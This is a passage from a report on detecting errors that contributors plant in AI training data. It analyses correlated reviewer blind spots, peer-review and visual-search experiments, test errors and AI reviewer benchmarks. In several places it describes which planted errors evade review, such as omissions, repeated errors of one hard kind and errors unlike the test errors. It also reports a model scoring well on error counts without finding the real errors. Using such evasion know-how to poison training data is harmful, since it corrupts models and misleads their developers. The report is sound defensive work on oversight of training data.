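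P(both reviewers miss) = (average of m)² + variance of m

If every error is equally hard to see, the variance is zero and the miss rate is 49%. The variance is largest when reviewers always see some errors and never see the rest, and the miss rate is then 70%. Adding reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below the share of errors that none of them can see.

Researchers in other fields have found the same effect. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) explains that two tests which tend to detect the same infected animals find fewer cases together than two independent tests would. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that the value of combining several ways to find faults depends both on how good each one is and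 on how far they depend on each other. Maisano and colleagues acknowledge that their own model assumes inspectors are independent, and that inspectors who tend to misjudge the same type of flaw would violate this assumption. The overlap between AI reviewers has to be measured, and a later section covers how.

### Ten errors of one kind

Blind spots matter even when only one person reads each item, because a contributor may plant the same kind of error many times. Suppose the musician from the first section submits ten transposed melodies, each with one note altered by a semitone. A reviewer who compares the two versions note by note will probably catch the first altered note they come to, while one who only checks the key will miss all ten.

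Suppose reviewers read the whole batch and miss each of the ten errors independently with a probability of 70%. The chance that they miss all ten is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so the detection probability is about 97%. Suppose instead there is a 30% chance that the review can reveal this kind of error at all. The miss rate for any one error is still 70%, but the detection probability is only 30%, because reviewers find either all ten errors or none.

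| Planted errors, all of one kind | 500 items read, independent misses | 500 items read, whole kind visible or invisible | All items read, independent misses | All items read, whole kind visible or invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 12% | 97% | 30% |
| 30 | 36% | 24% | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 78% | 30% | over 99.9% | 30% |
| 250 | 98% | 30% | over 99.9% | 30% |

For ten planted errors and a sample of 500, the two assumptions give almost the same detection probability. Such a sample rarely contains more than one of the errors, so it makes little difference whether reviewers would miss the others as well. The assumptions give different answers when the sample contains many planted errors, which is also when the simple formula gives the highest detection probabilities. The 98% for 250 planted errors is therefore much less reliable than the 14% for ten.

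Sometimes reviewers miss an error because they don't know enough to recognize it. Suppose three of a developer's ten reviewers know enough about clarinets to catch any wrong transposition, and the other seven never catch one. If the developer picks one reviewer at random to read a whole batch containing ten of these errors, the chance of detecting at least one is 30%. If it instead divides the items at random among all ten reviewers, with the same total number of reviews, each error has a 30% chance of reaching someone who can catch it, and the chance of detecting at least one rises to about 97%. Dividing the work doesn't help if none of the reviewers can recognize the error.

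### Why an average miss rate overstates detection

A milder version of the all-or-nothing problem arises whenever reviewers miss some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose reviewers miss 50% of the errors of one kind and 90% of another. A contributor plants ten errors, all of one kind, and is equally likely to choose either kind. A full review misses all ten errors 0.1% of the time if they are the easier kind and 35% of the time if they are the harder kind, which averages to about 17%. The review therefore has about an 83% chance of detecting the contributor. Applying the average miss rate of 70% to every error would give 97%.

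The average miss rate is misleading because the chance of missing every error, m^D, rises steeply as m approaches 1. A miss rate above the average therefore raises that chance much more than one equally far below the average lowers it. In a sample of 500, the effect is negligible for ten planted errors, but for 100 it reduces the detection probability from 78% to 66%.

A contributor who mixes the two kinds loses this advantage, because reviewers need to recognise only one of the errors. If five of the ten errors are the easier kind and five the harder kind, a full review detects at least one 98% of the time, slightly more often than if all ten had the average miss rate.

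The calculation also assumed that the contributor had no preference between the two kinds of error. Someone who knows which errors reviewers tend to overlook will choose the harder kind every time, which raises the miss rate to 90%. A full review then has a 65% chance of detecting at least one of ten such errors. The 500-item spot check has a 5% chance, about a third of the 14% calculated from the average miss rate.

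## How often human experts miss planted and rare errors

The 70% miss rate in the running example comes from experiments at medical journals. In each one, researchers put errors into a paper, sent it to the journal's own reviewers and counted how many errors the reviewers mentioned. Because the researchers knew how many errors they had planted, they could measure the miss rate, m, directly. Psychologists have also found that people searching images miss more targets when targets are rare. With only ten planted errors in 10,000 examples, the true miss rate for expert data could be higher than 70%.

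### Errors planted in journal papers

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers and received 221 reports. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and according to the review article *The Peer Review Process*, nobody found more than five. Hiding who wrote the paper or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to how well they did. One group that received the paper in the usual way, without knowing it was part of a study, did no better or worse than the others.

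Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) ran a later, larger trial at the BMJ, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*. They recruited about 600 of the journal's reviewers and sent each of them up to three papers over most of a year. The papers were published trials of different ways to organise clinical work, a subject that most medical reviewers could follow. The researchers removed the original authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Two researchers counted the major errors mentioned in each review without knowing who had written it, and their counts agreed closely.

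*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports the average number of major errors that reviewers found in each paper. *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022), a commentary on academic publishing, also gives the figures for minor errors and the number of reviewers per paper, which ranged from 418 to 522.

| Experiment | Errors in the paper | Average number found | Share missed |
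|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 75% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 major | 2.58 | 71% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 major | 2.71 | 70% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 major | 3.0 | 67% |
| Schroter and colleagues, all three papers | 5 minor | 0.85 to 1.09 | 78% to 83% |

The 70% miss rate in the running example is a round number from the middle of the range for major errors. The differences between these experiments have little effect on the example. With ten planted errors and 500 items reviewed, a miss rate of 67% gives a detection probability of 15%, and 75% gives 12%. It is much less certain that reviewers of training data miss errors at a similar rate to reviewers of medical papers.

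Detection also varied a good deal around these averages. In all three BMJ papers, the error that reviewers found most often was a biased method of assigning participants to groups, but many reviewers still missed it. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned the error, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers.

Some reviewers were also much better than others. If every reviewer had the same independent 29% chance of finding each major error in the first paper, the number each found would have a standard deviation of about 1.4. Houghton gives the actual figure as 1.9. The extra spread suggests that a reviewer who misses one error is more likely than average to miss the next. As the previous section explained, such correlated misses make the simple formula overstate the chance of detection when reviewers see many planted errors.

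Reviewers were far better at judging the papers as a whole than at listing their errors. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors, but 76% of them recommended rejection. One or two serious flaws are enough to justify rejecting a paper, so a reviewer can miss most of them and still reject it. If a contributor puts a single error into an otherwise excellent example, a reviewer who misses that error has no others to find.

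Reviewers may also check less carefully when they like the result. Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions* summarises a 2010 trial by Emerson and colleagues, who wrote two versions of a made-up study with identical methods sections, one reporting a positive result and the other no difference. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 planted errors in the no-difference version and 0.41 in the positive one. For the same reason, reviewers may miss more errors in examples whose conclusions they already believe.

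### Training and time

The BMJ trial mainly tested whether training helps. After the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop, a second received a self-taught package and a third received no training. Two to three months later, the self-taught group found on average 3.14 of the nine major errors in the second paper and the workshop group found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. Training reduced the miss rate from 76% to about 66%. In the running example, that would raise the chance of detecting at least one of ten planted errors from 11% to about 16%.

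The benefit of training didn't clearly last. On the third paper, about six months later, the trained groups were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for each reviewer's initial performance. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67), so the averages for the later papers probably slightly overstate how well BMJ reviewers find errors.

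Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve peer reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of short courses, feedback from editors and mentoring by a senior reviewer, and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. Schroter and colleagues point to earlier observational research that linked long training in statistics and epidemiology with better reviews, so a reviewer's background probably matters more than brief instruction.

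More time might not solve the problem either. According to *Impact of interventions*, the BMJ reviewers spent nearly two hours on each paper and still missed about 70% of the major errors. The running example assumes half an hour per item, and some of the contractors described earlier had ten minutes. But a training example is usually much shorter than a medical paper, so the time per page may be similar.

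### Code, databases and explicit rules

Ordinary review records can't provide a miss rate, because nobody knows how many errors there were to find. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* gives an example from the IEDB, a database in which specialists record immunology findings from published papers and a second person checks their entries. In a sample of 97 papers, the checkers found 192 problems, affecting 72 of the papers. Most were mistakes or omissions by the first person, and about half of those were major. The 192 could be nearly all the problems or a small part of them.

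Software developers face the same problem when they review code. *A Survey of Quality Assurance Practices in Biomedical Open Source Software Projects* estimates the chance of finding a defect as 1 − (1 − p)^i, where p is the chance that one reviewer finds it and i is the number of reviewers. The survey found that projects use at most three reviewers for a piece of code. If each had a 30% chance of finding a defect, the three together would find it 66% of the time. The formula assumes that reviewers are independent, which the survey describes as reasonable when they seldom meet. But reviewers who have never met can have the same training and overlook the same defects, so 66% is probably too high.

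Reviewers do far better when they can compare each item with an explicit rule. *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (2026) describes a test in which people decided whether invented patients met the entry criteria for a cancer drug trial. They classified 145 of 150 correctly, an error rate of about 3%. This isn't a miss rate as used here, because many of the patients may have had nothing for a reviewer to catch. Two reviewers still accepted an 83-year-old when the age limit was 80.

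An error that breaks a written rule is therefore a poor choice for a contributor who wants it to go unnoticed. To catch most of the BMJ errors, reviewers had to work out for themselves what was wrong with a study, and a subtle error in a medical or legal example is probably more like those.

### Why people miss rare targets

In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people without special training looked for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. They missed significantly more tools, and raised fewer false alarms, when only 2% of the images contained a tool than when half did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In later studies, making targets rare was alone enough to raise miss rates from about 10% to between 30% and 40%. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes the experiment and the research that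 followed.

The usual explanation comes from signal detection theory, which separates two things: how well a person can tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) and how much evidence they need before reporting a target (the threshold). Suppose a reviewer's impression of how wrong an item looks averages 0 for sound items and 2 for items with an error, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A reviewer who flags everything above 1 misses 16% of the errors and wrongly flags 16% of the sound items. If the threshold rises to 1.5, the reviewer misses 31% of the errors and wrongly flags 7% of the sound items, even though their sensitivity has not changed.

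*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026) is a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with one in which 40% to 60% did. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one were 1.8 standard deviations higher, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not reliably change.

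The true effect is probably smaller than 1.8. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that studies with weak results went unpublished. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. The direction of the effect is much more certain, and Caruso and colleagues expect almost any new visual search study to find a higher threshold when targets are rare.

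The shift was nearly one standard deviation larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right than when they got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people searching for rare targets mostly hear that they were right to report no target, and so come to expect none.

Attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had people look for a T among L shapes in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the experimenters asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. The analysis covers 60 people. Participants in the 10% group missed a larger share of their targets and, in several of the analyses, reported more mind wandering. People whose minds had wandered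 were less accurate.

In most of the statistical comparisons, mind wandering predicted mistakes so well that the rarity of the targets added little to the prediction. But Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, and their caution is sensible. For displays that contained a T, the best-fitting model left out rarity altogether, which, taken literally, would mean there was no low-prevalence effect to explain. The experimenters also asked people about mind wandering but did not control it, so a third factor, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering and the mistakes.

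Both explanations are plausible for a reviewer who has read forty faultless examples in a day, but they suggest different remedies. A reviewer with a high threshold for flagging errors needs a reason to flag more, while a bored reviewer needs shorter sessions or more varied work.

### Radiologists and baggage screeners

Even experienced people seem to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues asked radiologists to read 100 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer. With the radiologists' consent, they also slipped the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal screening work over many months, where only three or four women in every thousand have cancer. The radiologists missed about 30% of the planted cancers in their normal work, more than double the share they missed when half the cases showed cancer.

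Of these experiments, this one is closest to a spot check for planted errors, because experts did their usual job after someone else had hidden a few known targets in it. The hospital and the laboratory also differ in ways such as interruptions and workload, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. But the same pattern appears among specialists who read cervical smears and among newly trained airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices across their studies.

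Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, cite miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. They also list many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect, most of which failed. Having two people search together did not help, nor did forcing people to respond more slowly. Wolfe's group tried seven methods and succeeded only by mixing in short bursts of work in which targets were common and people received feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. Falsely telling people that they had missed targets had the same two effects. A developer could do something similar by adding test errors to its reviewers' work, which a later section covers.

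A developer could also choose its reviewers more carefully. Peltier and Becker describe a study of 40 people in which eight found every rare target and three found none. In their own experiment with 141 students, people who searched well when targets were common also tended to search well when they were rare, with a correlation of 0.67. A short test with many errors could therefore give a developer some indication of how well reviewers find rare ones. The students who did best on rare targets also took longer before deciding there was nothing to find, so firm time limits are likely to remove good reviewers' advantage.

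### From images and manuscripts to expert data

Both kinds of evidence differ from the running example in ways that could make 70% too high or too low. It may be too high partly because the journal papers contained so many errors. Schroter and colleagues suspect that some reviewers stopped looking once they had found enough to condemn a paper. Similarly, finding one abnormality makes radiologists less likely to report a second. Neither happens when an item contains only one error. Journal reviewers may also have noticed flaws but thought them not worth mentioning, and the researchers would have counted those as misses.

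On the other hand, contributors have a reason to disguise the errors they plant, unlike the researchers. Reviewers of training data may also be looking for something else, such as departures from a style guide in length, format or tone, and could overlook a false statement as a result. Wolfe describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. Only four reported a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had added to one of the scans.

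The journal experiments also don't show how well reviewers do after a warning about sabotage. Some of the BMJ reviewers found the original papers, realised someone had corrupted the copies and said they had looked harder as a result, but the trial doesn't report how many more errors they found. If a warning mainly lowers reviewers' threshold for flagging an error, they should miss fewer errors but also flag more sound work.

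It is also unclear how rare errors would seem to a reviewer of expert data. Ten planted errors in 10,000 items is 0.1%, lower than the rate of cancer in breast screening and far below the 2% to 5% in most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled. But the batch also contains honest errors, and in the two public datasets described earlier, between 2% and 6.4% of the items had wrong labels. Reviewers who regularly find honest errors may stay alert and keep their threshold low. This might not help them find the planted ones, because Peltier and Becker report that adding common targets failed as a way to help people find more of the rare ones.

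Reviewers of expert data also lack feedback on planted errors, because no one can tell them about errors that haven't been found. In visual search, a lack of feedback should weaken but not remove the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback and still found the effect.

In tasks that depend on judgement, the effect may disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe a study in which people compared photographs of unfamiliar faces and missed more mismatches when these were rare, but only if they received feedback. In other experiments, people sorted items one at a time into two categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, they began to put borderline cases into it that they had previously left out. Deciding whether a legal argument is sound is probably closer to these tasks than to looking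 for a T among L shapes. If reviewers of good work do the same, they will flag more and more trivial faults. That would fit the captioning project described earlier, although its reviewers may simply have been fussy.

If the low-prevalence effect carried over in full, a miss rate of 70% would rise to roughly 85%. This estimate assumes the same change in threshold as in the signal detection example, where an increase of half a standard deviation raised the miss rate from 16% to 31%, close to what happened to the radiologists. The table below shows the chance of detecting at least one planted error in a batch of 10,000 for this and other miss rates, assuming that reviewers miss errors independently.

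| Miss rate | 10 errors, 500 items read | 100 errors, 500 items read | 10 errors, all items read once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 22% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 70% | 14% | 78% | 97% |
| 85% | 7% | 53% | 80% |
| 95% | 2% | 22% | 40% |

If rarity raised the miss rate from 70% to 85%, a spot check of 500 items would be half as likely to catch a contributor who planted ten errors. If reviewers worked from explicit rules and missed only 30% of the errors they read, the check would be about twice as likely to catch the contributor as it would be at a 70% miss rate. It would still fail 70% of the time, because reviewers would read only one item in twenty.

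## Measuring reviewers with known test errors

A developer can measure its own reviewers' miss rate in the same way, instead of using one from medical journals. It does this by mixing known errors, called test errors, into their work.

### Estimating the miss rate

If the organiser of the review puts in s test errors and reviewers catch k of them, the estimated miss rate is

m ≈ 1 − k/s

Suppose the organiser takes 20 correct examples, puts one error into each and adds them to the 500 items that reviewers will read. If reviewers catch six of the 20, the estimated miss rate is 1 − 6/20, or 70%.

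With so few test errors, luck has a large effect on the result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, a standard formula that works well for small samples, puts the catch rate between

(p + z²/2s ± z√(p(1 − p)/s + z²/4s²)) / (1 + z²/s)

where p is k/s and z is 1.96. For six catches out of 20, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 15% to 52%, which means a miss rate of 48% to 85%. The table below shows the effect on the running example, and what would change if the organiser used ten times as many test errors.

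| Test errors caught | Miss rate (95% interval) | Detection of 10 planted errors, 500 items read | Detection of 100 planted errors, 500 items read | Detection of 10 planted errors, all items read once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 20 | 48% to 85% | 7% to 23% | 52% to 93% | 79% to over 99.9% |
| 60 of 200 | 63% to 76% | 11% to 17% | 70% to 84% | 94% to 99% |

Against ten planted errors, the 500-item check is weak at both ends of the range. Against 100, its chance of detection could be little better than 50% or quite high, and a test with 20 errors is too small to show which. Some published catch rates are based on even fewer known errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), human reviewers found nine recurring problems in an AI agent's conversations, and an automated reviewer had caught two of them, which gives a 95% interval of 6% to 55% for its catch rate.

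Estimating the miss rate to within ten percentage points takes about 80 test errors, and estimating it to within five takes about 320. At the review costs assumed earlier, 20 extra items cost about $1,050 to review and 320 cost about $16,800, more than half the price of the spot check. Someone also has to write the errors and keep the altered items out of the training data afterwards.

The interval also assumes that each test error is a separate trial. If one reviewer reads all 20, the result describes only that reviewer, so the organiser should spread the test errors across all ten reviewers.

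A reviewer should get credit only for pointing to the actual error, because someone who expects errors can report the right number of them without finding the right ones. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models proofread passages, with or without being told how many errors to expect. When GPT-5.4 was told the number, its score for reporting the right count rose from 0.58 to 0.99 out of 1, but its score for describing the right errors stayed at 0.20.

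Test errors can also help estimate how many real errors a sample contains. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, trace this idea to Mills, who proposed it for software testing in 1972. If reviewers catch six of 20 test errors and also find six real ones, the sample probably contains about 20 real errors, or 400 in the whole batch. The figure for the batch could be anywhere from about 230 to 820 because the catch rate is uncertain, and that range doesn't yet account for chance in the number of real errors found. The method works only if real errors are as easy to find as test errors. Briand and colleagues cite an objection from Musa, a specialist in software reliability, that errors put in on purpose are much easier to find.

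### Estimating the errors left behind from two reviewers

A developer can avoid writing test errors by having two people review the same items separately. One reviewer is not enough, because one person's counts cannot separate the number of errors from the share that the person catches (Gadrich and Katriel, 2017, *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*).

The method for two reviewers comes from biology, where it is called capture-recapture. Biologists catch some animals, mark them, release them and later catch a second group. If many animals in the second group carry marks, the population is probably small. In a review, the errors that the first reviewer finds correspond to the marked animals.

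Suppose the first reviewer finds a errors, the second finds b, and j of these are the same. The second reviewer found j of the a errors that the first one had "marked", which suggests a catch rate of j/a. If the second reviewer caught the same share of all the errors, then

total number of errors ≈ ab/j

For example, if one reviewer finds 12 errors (a), the other finds 10 (b), and 3 of these are in common (j), the estimated total is 12 × 10/3, or 40. The reviewers found 19 different errors, so about 21 remain. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. With 4 errors in common instead of 3, it would fall to 30, and with none it would require dividing by zero. A corrected formula by the statistician Chapman, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(j + 1) − 1, works even with no overlap and gives about 35 here.

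The calculation assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Consider the earlier case in which any reviewer catches 60% of one half of the errors and nobody ever notices the other half. If there are 40 errors, each reviewer finds 12 on average, all from the visible 20, and about seven of these are the same. The estimate comes to 20, so it leaves out every error that nobody can see. In general, if two equally good reviewers catch some errors more easily than others, the estimate is roughly

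actual number × (average catch rate)² / ((average catch rate)² + variance of the catch rate)

which is too low whenever the catch rate varies. The large overlap makes the reviewers look thorough when they have merely found the same easy errors.

El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the size of this problem by simulating reviews of a document with 30 errors. When all the errors were easy to find and both reviewers were good, Chapman's formula was typically exactly right. When 20 of the errors were nine times harder to find than the other 10, its typical estimate was 53% too low with two good reviewers, 57% too low with two average ones and 70% too low with two poor ones. They still recommend the formula for deciding whether to review a document again, because an estimate can be far off and still lead to the right decision.

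Real reviews show the same bias. Briand and colleagues tested estimation methods on records from software professionals at NASA who had checked documents with known errors. The estimates were generally too low, and no method was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers. With three, estimates from the method they recommend were typically 27% too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that capture-recapture underestimates the remaining errors, and proposed a correction based on past reviews.

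If a batch of 10,000 items contains ten planted errors, a sample of 500 contains 0.5 planted errors on average. Almost all the errors the two reviewers find will be honest ones, so the estimate mostly measures how well they find honest errors.

### Whether test errors make reviewers better

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Adding test errors makes errors more common, so the test errors might improve a review as well as measure it.

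Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues tested this in four experiments with students (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026). In the first, 102 people looked for a letter T among L shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each person did the task once without changes and once with 50 extra displays. After each extra display, the screen showed whether it had contained a T and circled the T if there was one. Some people saw the extra displays in one block, half of them with a T, while others saw them scattered through the task, all with a T. Both methods raised the share of Ts that people found in the original displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

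In the second experiment, which matters more for planted errors, 160 people looked for either a T or an O, and the researchers varied how many of the 50 extra displays, or probes, contained each letter. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more people improved at finding it. When all the probes contained one letter, they got no better at finding the other.

The third experiment, with 32 people, tracked eye movements to find out why. People tended to look first at shapes resembling the letter that most of the probes contained. The gain came mainly from looking in more promising places, since people didn't examine more shapes before giving up.

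In the fourth experiment, 81 people did the task with or without feedback on the probes. Overall, the share of targets they found rose from 69% to 74% when the task included probes. It rose from 71% to 79% for the letter used in 80% of the probes and from 67% to 70% for the letter used in the other 20%, though the second increase could easily be chance. Probes helped even without feedback, but Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, partly because people who miss a probe otherwise never learn that a target was there.

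A gain of about six percentage points would only slightly improve detection in the running example. If reviewers caught 36% of the errors they read instead of 30%, the chance of detecting at least one of ten planted errors would rise from 14% to 17%.

An earlier study was less encouraging. In some breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan and a third decides when they disagree. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) asked whether one reader could do better by spending the second reader's time on test images. Each participant read half as many ordinary images, 4% of which contained a target, and used the remaining time for test images that all contained one, raising the overall share of images with a target to 44%. The participants knew about the test images and received feedback on them.

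In the first of two experiments, people looked for a faint T against a noisy background. Those with test images probably found more targets than the pairs did, but may also have raised more false alarms. In the second, the targets were blurred discs that looked more like tumours. Detection again seemed to rise, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people were no better at telling targets from the background. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

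The two studies are compatible because Becker and colleagues compared test items with no test items, while Chen and Howe compared them with a second reader. Both studies used artificial images and mostly students, and Chen and Howe had only seven pairs of initial readers in each experiment. The difference in false alarms probably reflects the task, since a T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it and a blurred disc is not. A doubtful legal argument is more like the disc, so test errors in expert data may mostly make reviewers flag more of everything. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a sample of 500 would produce about 100 false flags. Checking them would take about $5,000 of a second expert's time, which a developer worried about sabotage might still accept.

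### Threat image projection

Airports already use test errors on a large scale. Threat image projection software adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to scans of real passengers' bags. A screener who spots one learns immediately that it was a test, and the system records each screener's hit rate. Many countries require airports to use this software. Under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

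Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. Much of the performance data is secret, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is.

The tests are also not always realistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible situation. Some objects seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some weapons lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had added the threat to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for threats inside bags.

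Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. But a screener who learns to spot badly inserted images can reach a high hit rate without getting better at finding bombs. Reviewers of expert data could do the same if one writer with a recognisable style wrote all the test errors.

### Errors unlike the test errors

Even perfectly realistic test errors measure only how often reviewers miss errors of the same kind. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer caught between 22% and 80% of planted errors, depending on their type. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which AI models checked answer keys and caught wrongly added items six to seven times as often as missing ones. To notice a gap, a reviewer has to think of what should be there rather than examine a statement already on the page.

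Suppose human reviewers have a similar weakness. The organiser's test errors are all false statements, and reviewers catch 30% of them. A contributor instead writes medical examples that each leave out one dangerous drug interaction, and reviewers catch only 5% of these. With ten planted errors and the 500-item check, the organiser would calculate a 14% chance of detecting at least one, but the true chance would be about 2%. For a full reading, the organiser would calculate 97%, but the true chance would be 40%. Using 200 test errors instead of 20 would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong miss rate.

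The organiser can use several kinds of test error and estimate a miss rate for each, but this requires many test errors. If 200 test errors cover ten kinds equally, there are only 20 of each, and every estimate is as uncertain as the one in the first example. Planning for the kind with the worst result would also be misleading, because even if the true catch rate were 30% for every kind, there would be about a two in three chance that reviewers caught three or fewer of the 20 for at least one kind.

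A better approach may be to pay specialists to write errors they expect reviewers to miss, with a bonus for each one that gets through. The miss rate should then be closer to what a determined contributor could achieve. It could still be too low, since a contributor may think of a kind of error that none of the specialists tried. Telling reviewers which test errors they missed is risky here too, because it shows them which errors get past review, and some reviewers are also contributors.

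## How often AI reviewers miss planted errors, and what checking everything changes

In the running example, people read only 500 of the 10,000 items because their time is expensive. An AI model can read all 10,000 for about the same money, so a planted error goes undetected only if the model fails to notice it. OpenAI's projects forbid human reviewers to use AI, but a developer can still run an AI check itself. Researchers have measured how many errors AI reviewers miss by planting errors in scientific papers, as the medical journals did.

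### What AI reviewers catch

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Litvak altered some statements and deleted others, such as a sentence on how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Eleven AI systems reviewed the papers, and another model checked their comments against the list of planted errors. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. One was a statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion.

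*Auditing AI peer reviewers* tests twelve systems on 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors have three levels of severity. A subtle one might be a number that differs in the second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, or a wrong sign on a minor term in an equation. The three strongest systems caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. They were GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code with similar instructions, and Skepthical, which the benchmark's authors built by combining models from three companies.

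An earlier test, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025), found much lower detection rates in 713 altered machine-learning papers, each with one error that undermined a central claim. GPT 5, the best of five models, found 39% of the errors when it could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. Newer models are probably better, but Xi and colleagues had removed the errors that models found easily, so the difference between the two sets of results doesn't measure progress.

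Detection rates in three other tests fall between or below these. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields, and their best system caught almost the same share as Litvak's. The checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested mostly small or freely downloadable models on 115 papers with one logical error each, and these models did worst of all.

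| Test | Planted errors | Caught by the best system | Caught by several systems together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 100 | 71% | 93% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 177 | 71% | not reported |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 180 | 81% | not reported |
| Nguyen and colleagues | four categories | 72% | 83% |
| *To Err Is Human* | 90 | 60% | not reported |
| Xi and colleagues | 713 | 39% | not reported |
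| Fang and colleagues | 115 | 27% | not reported |

Most of these figures are well above the 30% or so of errors that medical reviewers caught, but the errors were different and AI models did most of the marking. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, a person rechecked 132 verdicts on one paper and disagreed with five, all because the AI judges had credited a catch that the person would not have. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested newer Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong software changes. In one part of that study, a model under test helped to mark the reviews, and no person checked the marks.

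### Kinds of error, instructions and tools

Catch rates differ widely between kinds of error, which the overall rates don't show. The table below uses figures from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. The last two columns average over all the systems except two small ones that caught almost nothing.

| Kind of error | Three strongest systems, all severities, astrophysics | Same, machine learning | Average system, subtle errors, astrophysics | Same, machine learning |
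|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 18% to 47% | 53% to 60% | 9% | 22% |
| Numbers | 80% to 91% | 87% to 91% | 54% | 57% |
| Mathematics | 71% to 76% | 71% to 91% | 47% | 55% |
| General | 56% to 82% | 76% to 84% | 54% | 71% |

A citation error misstates what another paper found, so the reviewer has to know that paper or look it up. Skepthical always downloads and reads the cited papers it checks. It caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers too but never did. The subtle general errors were mostly typos and similar slips, which nobody would plant to damage a model, so the 57% to 73% range includes some errors that don't matter here.

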